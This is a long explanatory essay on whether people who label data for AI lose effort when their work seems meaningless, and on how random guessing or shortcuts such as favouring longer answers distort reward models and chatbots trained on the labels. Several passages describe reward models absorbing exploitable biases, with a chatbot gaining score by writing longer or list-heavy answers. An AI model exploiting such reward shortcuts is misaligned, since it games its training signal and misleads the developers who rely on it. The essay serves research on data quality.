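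Mental fatigue, which raises $c$ in the model, builds up more gradually with time spent on a tedious but demanding task. Chandler and Kapelner's labellers were much less accurate after their tenth image. This looks like fatigue, but the labellers chose how many images to label, and Chandler and Kapelner suspect that those who did the most were rushing. Assigning the number of images at random would show which explanation is right.

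An experimenter could separate fatigue from lost meaning by moving tired workers to a new task that plainly matters. They would still be tired, but the new purpose should restore any effort they had withheld because the old task seemed pointless. Among the archive workers studied by Chadi and colleagues, doubt carried over to a new task. Tiredness can't explain that result, because their survey came a week after the inventory.

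### Missing what is rare

People also miss things because they seldom come across them. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30% when they appeared in only 1% (described in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Targets are even rarer in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, at well below 1% (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*).

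Wolfe and a colleague proposed that people who seldom find a target give up on each image sooner and become more reluctant to report one. Mind wandering may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) draws the conclusion in its title from an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

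A sense of purpose can reduce these misses. Kunar and colleagues asked students and other volunteers without medical training to look for cancers in mammograms, and people missed fewer after reading why the search mattered medically. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people who were looking for letters but not those looking for cancers. Perhaps the pledge gave people a reason to try at the pointless letter search, while those searching mammograms already had one.

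Rewards don't remove the problem either. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards for different targets were unequal, but how often a target appeared still mattered more than its reward.

In the circuit-board experiment, the students who could rely on a robot also had rarer faults left to find, so either reliance or rarity could explain the result. A third group could help separate the two by working alone on boards where faults were as rare as the ones the robot left unmarked. If these students missed just as many faults, rarity would be enough to explain the result. Telling half of each group that the factory would ignore their reports would show whether lost meaning had a further effect.

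### Low pay and unclear instructions

Badly paid workers may also have the most reason to doubt that their work matters, so researchers using a survey could easily mistake the effect of pay for that of meaning. The experiments with letter sheets and cells avoided this by offering every group the same pay rates.

In the model, a fixed wage affects whether someone takes the job but not how carefully she does it, because she gets the money either way. Only pay that depends on care, the $b$ in the formula, should raise effort. The evidence is mixed. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites some earlier studies in which paying for performance increased engagement and others in which it had no effect. Higher fixed pay did not consistently improve labels.

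A sense of purpose did not make people much cheaper to hire in Chandler and Kapelner's experiment. Workers who believed they were helping cancer researchers earned an average of $1.34 an hour, compared with $1.41 for those who were told nothing about the purpose, and the difference could be chance. To test whether lost meaning or resentment over pay lowers effort, an employer could give a random half of its workers an unexpected raise, on both a purposeful project and one they know to be pointless. The raise should increase effort on both projects if resentment is the cause, but effort on the pointless project should still lag behind if the cause is lost meaning.

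Unclear instructions can also lead to work that looks careless. A worker who can't tell what counts as a right answer gains little by trying harder, even if she cares about the result and the developer uses every label. Chandler and Kapelner largely ruled this out by giving all their groups the same practical instructions and a quiz, but labelling projects often don't. An employer could test for confusion by rewriting the instructions for some workers and explaining the purpose to others. If confusion is the cause, clearer instructions should improve agreement even without the explanation, whereas workers who see no point in the task would still rush after understanding the new instructions.

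### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Automation bias leads people to overlook problems that a system doesn't flag and to follow its wrong advice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

In an experiment close to AI feedback work, Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures taken from company reports. The figures supposedly came from an AI system. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who did not. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was participants' opinion of AI in a survey a week earlier, with sceptics catching errors more reliably.

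Everyone checked the same kind of figures for the same purpose, so lost meaning doesn't explain why the extra work mattered. Having to correct an error raises $c$, the cost of effort. Someone with a favourable view of AI instead expects the figure to be right and sees little reason to look for a mistake, which may be why the bonus did so little. To test the role of meaning, an experimenter could repeat the task and vary both the work needed to correct an error and whether participants believe anyone will use their corrections.

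Relying on a machine can also be sensible. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability $p$, a check finds that mistake with probability $q$, and an undetected mistake costs $L$. A check that costs $k$ is worthwhile only if

$$pqL > k.$$

If the machine is wrong once in 100 cases, a check finds 70% of mistakes and each mistake costs $20, then a check saves 14 cents on average. If the check takes 50 cents' worth of time, even a devoted employee should skip it. If the machine is wrong once in 20 cases, the same check saves 70 cents on average and is worth doing.

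The students in the circuit-board experiment had seen the robot mark the first 72 faults correctly before it missed one. A standard rule for estimating risk from a perfect record would have put the chance of it missing the next fault at 1 in 74. The rule assumes that the robot's performance stays the same. It didn't, but the students could not have known that. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to help human judges who know that an AI system is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

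Reasonable trust and dispensability both involve a low $\lambda$, because checking really does change less when the machine is very good. To tell trust from lost meaning, an experimenter could vary the machine's error rate and tell the checkers what it is. People whose trust is reasonable should check more when the machine gets worse. People who believe that the developer ignores their corrections have no reason to check more, however bad the machine becomes, but they should start checking again if they learn that the developer acts on what they find. Someone with a strong automation bias might not respond to either piece of information.

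## What is known about meaning and effort among people who label data for AI?

Many people who label data for AI don't know what their work is for, and some believe they are training their own replacements. Researchers have recorded these doubts in surveys and interviews, but nobody appears to have measured whether labellers who have them are less careful than others.

Many labellers use chatbots to do written tasks, some learn to give the answers their reviewers expect, and people who see an AI system's suggested labels often adopt them. A loss of meaning could contribute to all of these behaviours, but so could pay, time limits and ordinary trust. In experiments where people knew their choices would train an AI system, some gave up money to train it well.

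### Two surveys with different sponsors

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers and contractors, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% believed they were training it to replace other people's.

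The organisers tested the questions on union members, then recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks. Workers with a grievance were probably more likely to take part, so the survey shows that a good number of labellers hold the belief but can't show how common it is among all labellers.

A larger survey had more positive results. For Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), the consultancy Oxford Economics analysed answers from 914 American annotators on the platform Outlier. Scale AI, which sells training data, owns Outlier and paid for the study. Income had attracted 94% of the annotators to the work, flexible hours 91%, and a passion for AI or an interest in the industry nearly 70%. Three quarters hoped to use their new skills in a future job in AI or technology.

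Oxford Economics emailed randomly selected annotators, which is a better method than an open call on social media. But answering was voluntary, and people who had left in frustration were probably less likely to reply.

The two surveys are compatible because they covered different things. The Outlier annotators could agree that money, hours, hobbies, professional development or an interest in AI had attracted them, but the list did not cover whether the work seemed useful or whether they expected a machine to take it over.

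People can take a job for the money and still work harder when they see a point in it, so the figure of 94% does not mean that purpose is unimportant to labellers. The workers who labelled cells for Chandler and Kapelner also worked for money, and more of them kept going when they thought they were helping cancer researchers.

### Training a replacement

Some workers in the union survey gave concrete reasons for expecting AI to replace them. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer on Google projects, had thought her team was safe because its AI tool could not check all 400 style rules the writers followed, but the rulebook was shrinking to about 200. A worker in Texas had rated an AI system's attempts at tasks that involved rating AI. Others were less worried, and one senior rater pointed to forecasts that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates.

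Fear of training their own replacement doesn't always stop people from working hard. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who lost her marketing work to ChatGPT. Mercor then hired her to help train a model to do the same kind of work. The idea of doing this depressed her, but she enjoyed the job and thought it paid well. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and soon cancelled it. When the company offered her another project, rating conversations between a chatbot and its users, she worked until she had to sleep.

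Katya needed money for a flat, so her long hours are weak evidence of whether the work meant anything to her, and no evidence of how carefully she rated. Contractors who spoke to Advisor Perspectives also called Mercor's pay excellent. A person who expects to lose her profession may want to earn as much as she can while the work lasts.

If this fear reduces effort, it probably does so by making people care less about the result, not by making them want to spoil it. A worker who thinks good labels will put her out of work does have a reason to label badly, so in theory the fear could do more harm than ordinary indifference. But the reason is weak, because many other people are training the same model and her mistakes would hardly delay it. They could also get her suspended at once, which had happened to 31% of the workers in the union survey.

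### Not knowing what the work is for

Labellers often can't judge the purpose of their work because their employers keep it secret. Katya's managers called the developer only "the client" and never explained what the project was for. Mercor's experts work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Advisor Perspectives. A recruiter approached a woman in Texas about a job with a vague title, and she ended up rating Google's AI, according to the Guardian report that Casilli reposted. In Africa, *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) traced 17 labelling firms across 43 countries. Most of the firms' clients were in North America and Europe, and the paper attributes the previous lack of knowledge about the firms to the industry's secrecy.

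These workers resemble the no-context group in the cell-labelling experiment. That group labelled fewer images than people who knew the purpose, but its labels were at most slightly less accurate. If labellers react the same way, secrecy would mainly make them stop sooner, and a developer who checked only the quality of each label would notice little difference.

But the comparison may understate the effect, because AI labellers sometimes have reason to suspect that their labels will do harm, and the people who clicked on "objects of interest" had little. When an employer doesn't explain the purpose of the work, workers can imagine one that they would refuse to support. One worker who had labelled satellite images told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about wanting to know that the end product was "not something horrible". Another, who had worked for Outlier, assumed that the work would be used for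 warfare and policing.

Labellers can also imagine a good purpose for their work. *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws on 16 interviews with labellers in China and on nine weeks that one of the researchers spent as an intern in a labelling centre. Many of the workers thought their work was vital to AI systems, though they understood little about how those systems work. That loose connection is enough to count as purpose in the sense Ariely and colleagues use.

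An essay published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, draws on its author's research in a rural Chinese county where over 70% of the annotators were women from nearby villages. It describes their checks on AI models before release as a way of protecting the public. This is the researcher's interpretation, and the women may see the job differently.

### Who notices the work?

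Labellers in very different places complain about a lack of recognition. For *Ghostcrafting AI*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months among platform workers in Bangladesh, who had hoped the work would bring them prestige but remained invisible to the people who used its results. African data workers in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* wanted others to recognise their qualifications and skills. An American rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that companies treat workers like him as "little more than employee ID numbers".

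For *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025), who is affiliated with the labelling company Sapien AI, surveyed 30 annotators in Latin America. One Venezuelan annotator says that few people around them know what the job involves, and that people are always surprised to hear about it.

Most of these complaints are about status, which is broader than the recognition experimenters have studied. For the MIT students who searched letter sheets, it was enough that someone looked at each sheet and filed it, without any public credit. A labeller could get this kind of recognition from an attentive reviewer without having any standing in the industry, or lack it despite an impressive title.

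The union survey has some evidence on this narrower kind of recognition. Only 14% of respondents said that their employer had made it completely clear how it would evaluate them. Some had work rejected without an explanation, so although a person or program had evidently checked it, they learned only that it had failed. One asked how anyone could improve without knowing the reason.

Poor recognition also tends to come with poor pay, so their effects are hard to separate. Half of Mushro's respondents said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a summary of The Verge's interviews with more than two dozen annotators, links their disillusionment to low pay, uncertain schedules and increasingly complex tasks. Such conditions might make anyone stop trying, even if the work clearly mattered.

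Yet some workers do more than they have to. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that many took pride in shaping what AI systems produce and were frustrated when confusing targets kept them from doing it well. One rater, who had once supported victims of crime and knew how to cope with disturbing content, felt that "someone has to train the bot" and always signed up for tasks that contained it.

### Handing the work to a chatbot

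Labellers can cut their effort most by letting a chatbot do the task, and many began doing so soon after ChatGPT appeared. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke recordings and a program that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

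Later that year, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at around 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use a model, and making it harder by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Summaries written with a model were good but resembled one another, while those from workers asked not to use one contained fewer of the essential keywords. An employer who only wanted summaries might therefore have been better off using the chatbot, but its summaries were the wrong data for studying how people summarise.

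Some crowdworkers still use language models to write their answers. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen signs that workers were using language models. Among those with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% had seen such signs, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a study in which 34% of participants on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific admitted using a model for open-ended questions.

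None of these figures is exact. The researchers who noticed such use relied mostly on writing style and unusually fast answers, so they could have missed careful users and wrongly suspected other workers. The 44 is the number of researchers who had seen such use, not the number of workers responsible for it.

People may use a chatbot because the task means nothing to them, but they have other reasons too. A worker who gets a fixed price for each summary can earn more per hour by pasting in one written by a chatbot. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to answer parts of it. Nobody had told them not to, but they were studying or worrying about this problem and presumably saw some point in the survey.

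Sometimes the employer suggests that raters use AI. Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's AI models for the contractor GlobalLogic, said that managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, so they could finish in five minutes instead of researching for an hour. More than two thirds of the workers in the union survey had target times for their tasks, and over half of those workers said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. A rater who asks Gemini under these conditions might still care a great deal about getting the answer right.

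An employer could measure how much lost meaning contributes to chatbot use by explaining a project's purpose to a random half of its workers and comparing how often each half uses a chatbot. Nobody appears to have done this. The closest evidence comes from the caption experiment by Almog and colleagues, in which people who expected an AI judge pasted more, but that experiment changed who would read the work rather than what it was for.

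All these studies involved writing. Workers who only choose the better of two answers leave no text to examine, so it's even harder to tell whether they asked a chatbot.

### Learning what the checker wants

Labellers can also work hard at passing checks instead of finding the right answer. *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this from nine months of fieldwork in China. Clients demanded very high accuracy, and workers did a lot of hidden work to turn ambiguous material into labels that looked certain.

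Their 2024 paper describes how labels were checked. An annotator's labels went to a reviewer, then to a quality inspector, then to the client's staff, who sometimes also tested them with an algorithm. If the labels failed at any stage, they were sent back or the whole project failed. Clients usually required more than 95% accuracy, and workers who fell short could lose pay, be suspended or have to retrain without pay. One worker said that accuracy "means meeting clients' requirements". Workers also tended to defer to a machine's output, which they often saw as a possible source of the right answer.

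Semafor's *The hidden army of workers in China influencing how AI is built* reports that annotators at an organisation called ENABLE often heard audio clips differently from their reviewers. To get their work approved, they trained themselves to hear what the reviewers would hear. The researcher Di Wu, whose study *Good for tech* appears to be the source of the report, describes a committed and skilled team of disabled workers.

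They may also have been doing what the employer needed. Wu writes that the system worked better with a stable group of annotators who judged things alike. If everyone transcribes an unclear word differently, a model can't learn much from it. But if the reviewers share a mistaken habit, the annotators learn it too, and their labels will match even though they are wrong.

In the model of effort in the previous section, a worker can try hard in the hope of a reward or because she cares about the result. Both motives lead her to the same label when a recording is clear, but when it is unclear, hope of a reward leads her to guess what the reviewer thinks, and only caring about the result leads her to listen again. A worker who has lost her sense of purpose could therefore put in as much effort and pass as many checks as before, but give the developer less of her own judgement.

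How often this happens is unknown, because fieldwork can show how workers reason but not how many labels change as a result. Workers elsewhere face similar pressures. Miceli and Posada's *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) found that instructions, narrow interfaces and accuracy scores shape what labellers record, as well as their own judgement. A business expert on Outlier told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without business expertise had marked down one of the expert's answers. Managers often avoided a proper appeal and advised workers to raise their average by doing more tasks.

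### Correcting an AI system's labels

In many projects, labellers see an AI system's answer before giving their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how this affects labellers' answers in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied to each, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

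Without help, the workers chose about 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen. When they could see GPT-4's choices, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. Seeing the suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. Workers without suggestions found 4 excerpts in which someone based a decision on data, while those who saw them found 19.

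Other results suggest that this wasn't reduced effort, though it looks like it. Workers with suggestions from GPT-4 took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those without, although they also had one more question to answer, which may explain the extra time. They did no worse on test questions about clear cases, and they felt they understood the task better. The suggestions may have drawn their attention to themes they would have overlooked, or made a doubtful theme seem reasonable. People working alone often disagreed with one another, so there is no firm standard for judging whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse.

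The experiment does show that agreement can be misleading. When GPT-4's suggestions were already highlighted on the screen, all five workers agreed with it on 38% of its themes, up from 8%. An employer could easily mistake this agreement for greater care. A developer who used the assisted labels to grade GPT-4 would have scored it at 0.79 out of 1, compared with 0.47 using the labels people chose alone.

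Beck and colleagues could count mistakes because the emissions figures in their experiment were either right or wrong. People who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong figures than people who only had to flag them, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group, and this difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' backgrounds and attitudes. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to report errors without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

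Whether that is harmful depends on the project. Fewer false alarms save time if another person checks every flagged item, but if nobody rechecks the items a labeller accepts, the missed errors end up in the data.

Some errors were also hard to fix with more effort. People caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the definitions of different kinds of emissions. A labeller who misunderstands a definition will accept the wrong figure however much she cares about the climate.

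Beck and colleagues think their participants were already trying hard. A bonus didn't improve their work, they spent longer on each screen than expected, and some sent messages saying they found the task motivating. The bonus result is weak evidence, because many people may have decided that 75 pence, paid only to the most accurate 10%, wasn't worth pursuing.

The experiment also provides some evidence against the idea that a good machine soon makes people careless. Half of the participants began with three correct figures and the others with three wrong ones, and the two groups did equally well on the remaining seven. But three examples may be too few to build trust. In the study where students checked circuit boards after a robot, they had seen the robot make no mistakes on 240 pictures.

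### People who know they are training an AI

Neither of these experiments varied whether people thought their labels would have any effect. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) came closer in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. In five experiments, people played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. A person who turns down $2 out of $10 therefore gives up $2 to punish an unfair offer.

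Players who knew that their answers would train an AI system to make offers refused unfair offers more often than other players. Refusing cost them money but trained the system to make fair offers. They did this even when only other people would face the system. When they returned later and learned that their answers would no longer train anything, they still refused unfair offers more often.

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) found this generosity to be more limited in *Artificial intelligence, ethics, and intergenerational responsibility*. Their participants divided money between themselves and others, and their choices trained an algorithm that would make similar decisions for people in the future. Knowing this led them to share more equally, but only if the algorithm might later decide their own pay too.

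In a related experiment, the same economists varied how much each participant's choices influenced an algorithm. Participants chose more selfishly when the algorithm learned from many people than when it learned mainly from their own choices. This is an effect of dispensability in a setting much like a labeller's, since a reward model also learns from many people.

These experiments show that some people will pay to teach a machine something they believe in. But the participants were dividing money, which draws on their values and takes little concentration, so the experiments can't show whether a labeller would read a long answer more carefully if she knew her work would train a model. Labellers usually know that they are training an AI system, but they are seldom told what it will do, and each of them supplies only a tiny part of what it learns.

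## What does careless feedback do to the model trained on it?

Careless feedback weakens what a model learns if people answer at random, but a developer can make up for this by collecting more comparisons. If people instead follow a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, their feedback can teach the model the wrong thing, and more comparisons made with the same shortcut only repeat the mistake. Experiments broadly support this, though they use computer programs to simulate careless people. Nobody appears to have trained a model on labels from people who thought their work was pointless.

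### Guessing at random

Suppose careful raters prefer the better of two answers with probability $p$, and a share $\varepsilon$ of all judgements are coin tosses. A coin toss favours the better answer half of the time, so that answer now wins with probability

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)p + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

If $p = 0.75$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, then $p' = 0.70$. The better answer still gets most of the votes, but its lead over an even split is multiplied by $1-\varepsilon$, falling from 25 points to 20. Random error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the developer needs about $1/0.8^2 \approx 1.56$ times as many to detect the smaller lead equally reliably. The exact figure is somewhat higher, because votes that split more evenly also vary more. At this rate, 10,000 comparisons with 20% guesses provide about as much information as 6,400 careful ones.

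Guessing also pushes the scores closer together, and extra comparisons don't fix that. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between these two answers' scores falls from 1.10 points to 0.85. Large gaps shrink much more. If careful raters prefer a harmless answer to a dangerous one 999 times in 1,000, the two scores should differ by 6.9 points. If raters make a fifth of their judgements at random, they choose the harmless answer only about 90% of the time, and the gap falls to 2.2 points. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly but scores a terrible one as only moderately bad.

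A developer who knows how many labels are wrong can correct for the errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that subtracts the expected effect of reversed labels during training. The formula fails when half of the labels are reversed, because the labels then contain no information.

### Following a shortcut

Now suppose that 20% of judgements simply pick the longer answer, and that careful raters prefer the better answer 60% of the time. When the better answer is shorter, it wins only $0.8 \times 0.6 = 48\%$ of comparisons, so the model learns to rate the worse answer higher. With about a hundred such comparisons, the worse answer would come out ahead roughly two times in three, and with 10,000 it would almost always do so. If the careless 20% had guessed at random instead, the better answer would have won 58% of comparisons.

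The shortcut reverses the result only when careful raters are closely divided. If they prefer the shorter answer more than 62.5% of the time, that answer still wins, but by a smaller margin than it should.

Training the chatbot then magnifies the error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) sets out the standard result for an ideally trained chatbot, in which a score gap of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of giving the higher-scoring answer by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at first, training on careful judgements would make it favour the better answer by 58 to 1. With random guesses the odds would be 25 to 1, and with the shortcut it would favour the worse answer by 2.2 to 1.

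A rater's lazy habit biases the model only if the habit depends on some feature of the answer. If the software shuffles the positions, always choosing the left-hand answer is no worse than guessing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, similarly concludes that systematic errors act much like noise when a model can't exploit them. A habit of favoring longer answers is easy to exploit, because a chatbot can always write more.

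Labellers take shortcuts, but it is unclear how many judge by length. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), always picking the longer answer matches about 57% of human choices in each of two large datasets. If length were unrelated to quality, 14% of judgements made purely by length would be enough to produce that figure. But longer answers are often more complete, so careful people may choose them too. In *Cheems* (2025), people tended to prefer the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was large, which doesn't look like simply choosing the longer answer every time.

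### Experiments with added noise

Most experiments reverse a fixed share of labels chosen at random. A guess is wrong only half the time, so reversing 10% of labels has the same effect as replacing 20% of judgements with guesses.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a small model to summarise posts and hold conversations. A larger model supplied the "true" preferences, so they could control how many labels were wrong. They measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's answers beat those it gave before this training. Each further 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when under 30% of labels were wrong, but by 20 to 30 points when over 40% were. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, which is the error rate expected from someone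 who guesses on nine judgements in ten and gets the other right.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, came closer to imitating tired people. They started with labels that recorded which answer was better and by how much, then replaced some with random labels to represent raters who are tired, confused or inattentive. The table shows how often a reward model trained on the resulting labels picked the better answer on a standard test.

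| Labels replaced | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.1% | 93.0% | 89.4% | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| Difficult chat | 72.8% | 67.8% | 63.6% | 54.8% | 44.1% |
| Safety | 89.7% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 74.3% | 48.0% |
| Reasoning | 80.4% | 72.2% | 61.9% | 72.4% | 66.8% |
| Average | 84.3% | 80.4% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 53.2% |

Replacing a quarter of the labels hardly changed scores on ordinary chat, but it lowered them by 5 points on difficult chat and 8 on reasoning. A developer who tested only easy cases might miss the damage. The reasoning scores are erratic, though. A model trained entirely on random labels still got 66.8% on reasoning, so small differences there mean little. On a second test, replacing a quarter of the labels did not change the average score.

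Afsharrad and colleagues also tried a milder kind of carelessness, moving labels one step up or down the scale, so that "better" might become "slightly better". Even when they did this to every label, the average was 84.6%, about the same as with no noise. Discouraged workers may make similar errors, since Chandler and Kapelner's labellers mainly lost precision when they knew their work would be discarded. If discouraged raters still notice which answer is better and are careless only about how much better, they might barely harm the reward model.

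*TLRS-DPO* (2026) reversed 20% of labels and trained chatbots directly on the comparisons. Scores on a test of chatbot answers fell by 8.7% with the standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), but by only 2.9% with a new method that concentrates its corrections on the riskiest words. Better training methods can therefore prevent much of the harm from random errors.

People make more mistakes when judging long or difficult answers. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) added labeling errors whose likelihood depended on features such as the length of the answers and how predictable their wording was. A small model trained with DPO on one dataset picked the better answer 68.2% of the time with no added errors, 58.6% with 20% of labels reversed and 51.9% with 40% reversed. On another dataset, reversing only 10% of labels cut the model's win rate against its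 starting version from 87% to 34%.

That design only partly resembles fatigue. The program's rule for choosing labels began from random settings, and Xu and colleagues adjusted it only so that it would reverse the intended number of labels, so it didn't necessarily pick the pairs that people find hard. It also reversed every label it picked, whereas a tired person who guesses is right half the time. Some of the results are also puzzling. As the errors increased on the first dataset, the win rate fell from 67% to 56% and then rose to 64%.

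### How a small bias grows

A shortcut can affect a reward model even when it appears in very few comparisons. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with 71,600 comparisons that contained no lists. They added about 500 in which the preferred answer was the other answer reformatted as a list. The reward model's preference for lists in matched pairs rose from 51% to 77.5%. With only about 100 added comparisons, it rose to 71.5%. Chatbots trained with biased reward models used more lists and bold text in their answers. The effect was strongest when the chatbot kept writing new answers for the reward model to score.

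These 500 comparisons had an unusually strong effect because nothing in the other data counteracted them. In an ordinary project, careful raters would sometimes reject a list, which would weaken the bias. So the experiment shows how easily a reward model learns a shortcut, but not how many careless judgements a real project can tolerate.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) found signs of the same problem in existing data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Reward models trained on this data disagreed with the majority of a new group of human judges on more than half of the test pairs, in which the answers differed mainly in jargon. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in taste between the new judges and the original raters, rather than from the reward models.

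Removing a shortcut that reward models are known to use can also make them worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work in which balancing the data by length made reward models less dependent on length but also less accurate overall. Their failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

### What agreement can reveal

Developers can't rely on agreement between raters to find these problems. Suppose careful raters prefer the better answer 60% of the time, and the better answer is the longer one in half of all pairs. The table shows what happens when a fifth of judgements are careless.

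| | All careful | 20% guess | 20% pick the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater picks a better but shorter answer | 60% | 58% | 48% |
| A majority of five picks it | 68% | 65% | 46% |
| Two raters agree, averaged over all pairs | 52.0% | 51.3% | 53.3% |

Taking a majority vote among raters reduces the error from guessing but slightly increases the error from a shortcut they share. Agreement between raters falls a little when they guess and rises a little when they share a shortcut, so the shortcut looks like an improvement even though it does more harm. Most managers wouldn't notice either change in agreement because both are so small.

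Honest disagreement can be mistaken for carelessness. If careful raters prefer an answer 75% of the time and a fifth of judgements are random guesses, two raters agree 58% of the time. They agree just as often if nobody guesses but opinion is divided 70 to 30. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in one widely used human dataset are noisy. Random guessing alone could produce that figure only if people guessed on 78% of judgements, which is hard to believe. Much of this "noise" is probably ambiguity or differences in taste.

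Many methods for cleaning data treat disagreement as error. *RE-PO* (2025), for example, treats each label as a possibly corrupted version of one true preference, so someone with an unusual but sincere opinion looks unreliable. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation and criticises this habit. Harvey and colleagues distinguish mistakes from ambiguous items, impossible items, subjective questions and differences between annotators, and argue that each needs a different remedy.

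Showing a rater the same pair twice can help detect guessing. A rater with unusual but stable tastes will give the same answer both times, while one who guesses on a fifth of judgements will repeat her answer only about 82% of the time. Catching a rater who consistently uses a shortcut requires planted test items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Developers can also use other models to find labels that look wrong. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One of the best was to remove a comparison when most of six reward models disagreed with its label. This raised the trained model's average score on all four datasets, in one case from 6.3 to 8.5. Reversing those labels instead lowered the score on that dataset to 3.2. However, *RLTHF* (2025) produced better models by reversing the 20% to 25% of human labels that a model flagged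 as wrong. AI models judged the results in Yeh and Li's study, so the higher scores could reflect tastes the judges shared with the reward models rather than better quality.

### When most feedback comes from models

When models make most of the judgements and the developer relies on a small set of human judgements to keep the models accurate, the harm from careless people depends on how the developer uses the human set.

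Suppose an AI judge compares 100,000 pairs and people also judge 1,000 of them. If the developer simply mixes the two sets together, the human judgements are about 1% of the data, and carelessness in a fifth of them hardly matters. But the developer may instead use the human set to estimate the AI judge's bias and correct all of its labels:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{AI rate on all pairs} + (\text{human rate} - \text{AI rate on the shared pairs}).$$

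Suppose the AI judge picks the longer answer 55% of the time, while careful people would pick it 50% of the time. The correction should lower the judge's rate to 50%. But if people choose by length alone in 20% of their judgements, they pick the longer answer 60% of the time overall, and the correction raises the rate to 60%. About 200 careless judgements would then make 100,000 labels worse than they were before the correction.

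*ABC-Align* (2026) combines human and model labels. Like similar methods, it assumes that human errors are random, and in its simulation only the model that supplies labels has a consistent bias. That assumption fits raters who occasionally guess, but not raters who take the same shortcut. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that shared working conditions could push many raters in the same direction. They calculate that if judgements within each group had a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 could provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among these workers.

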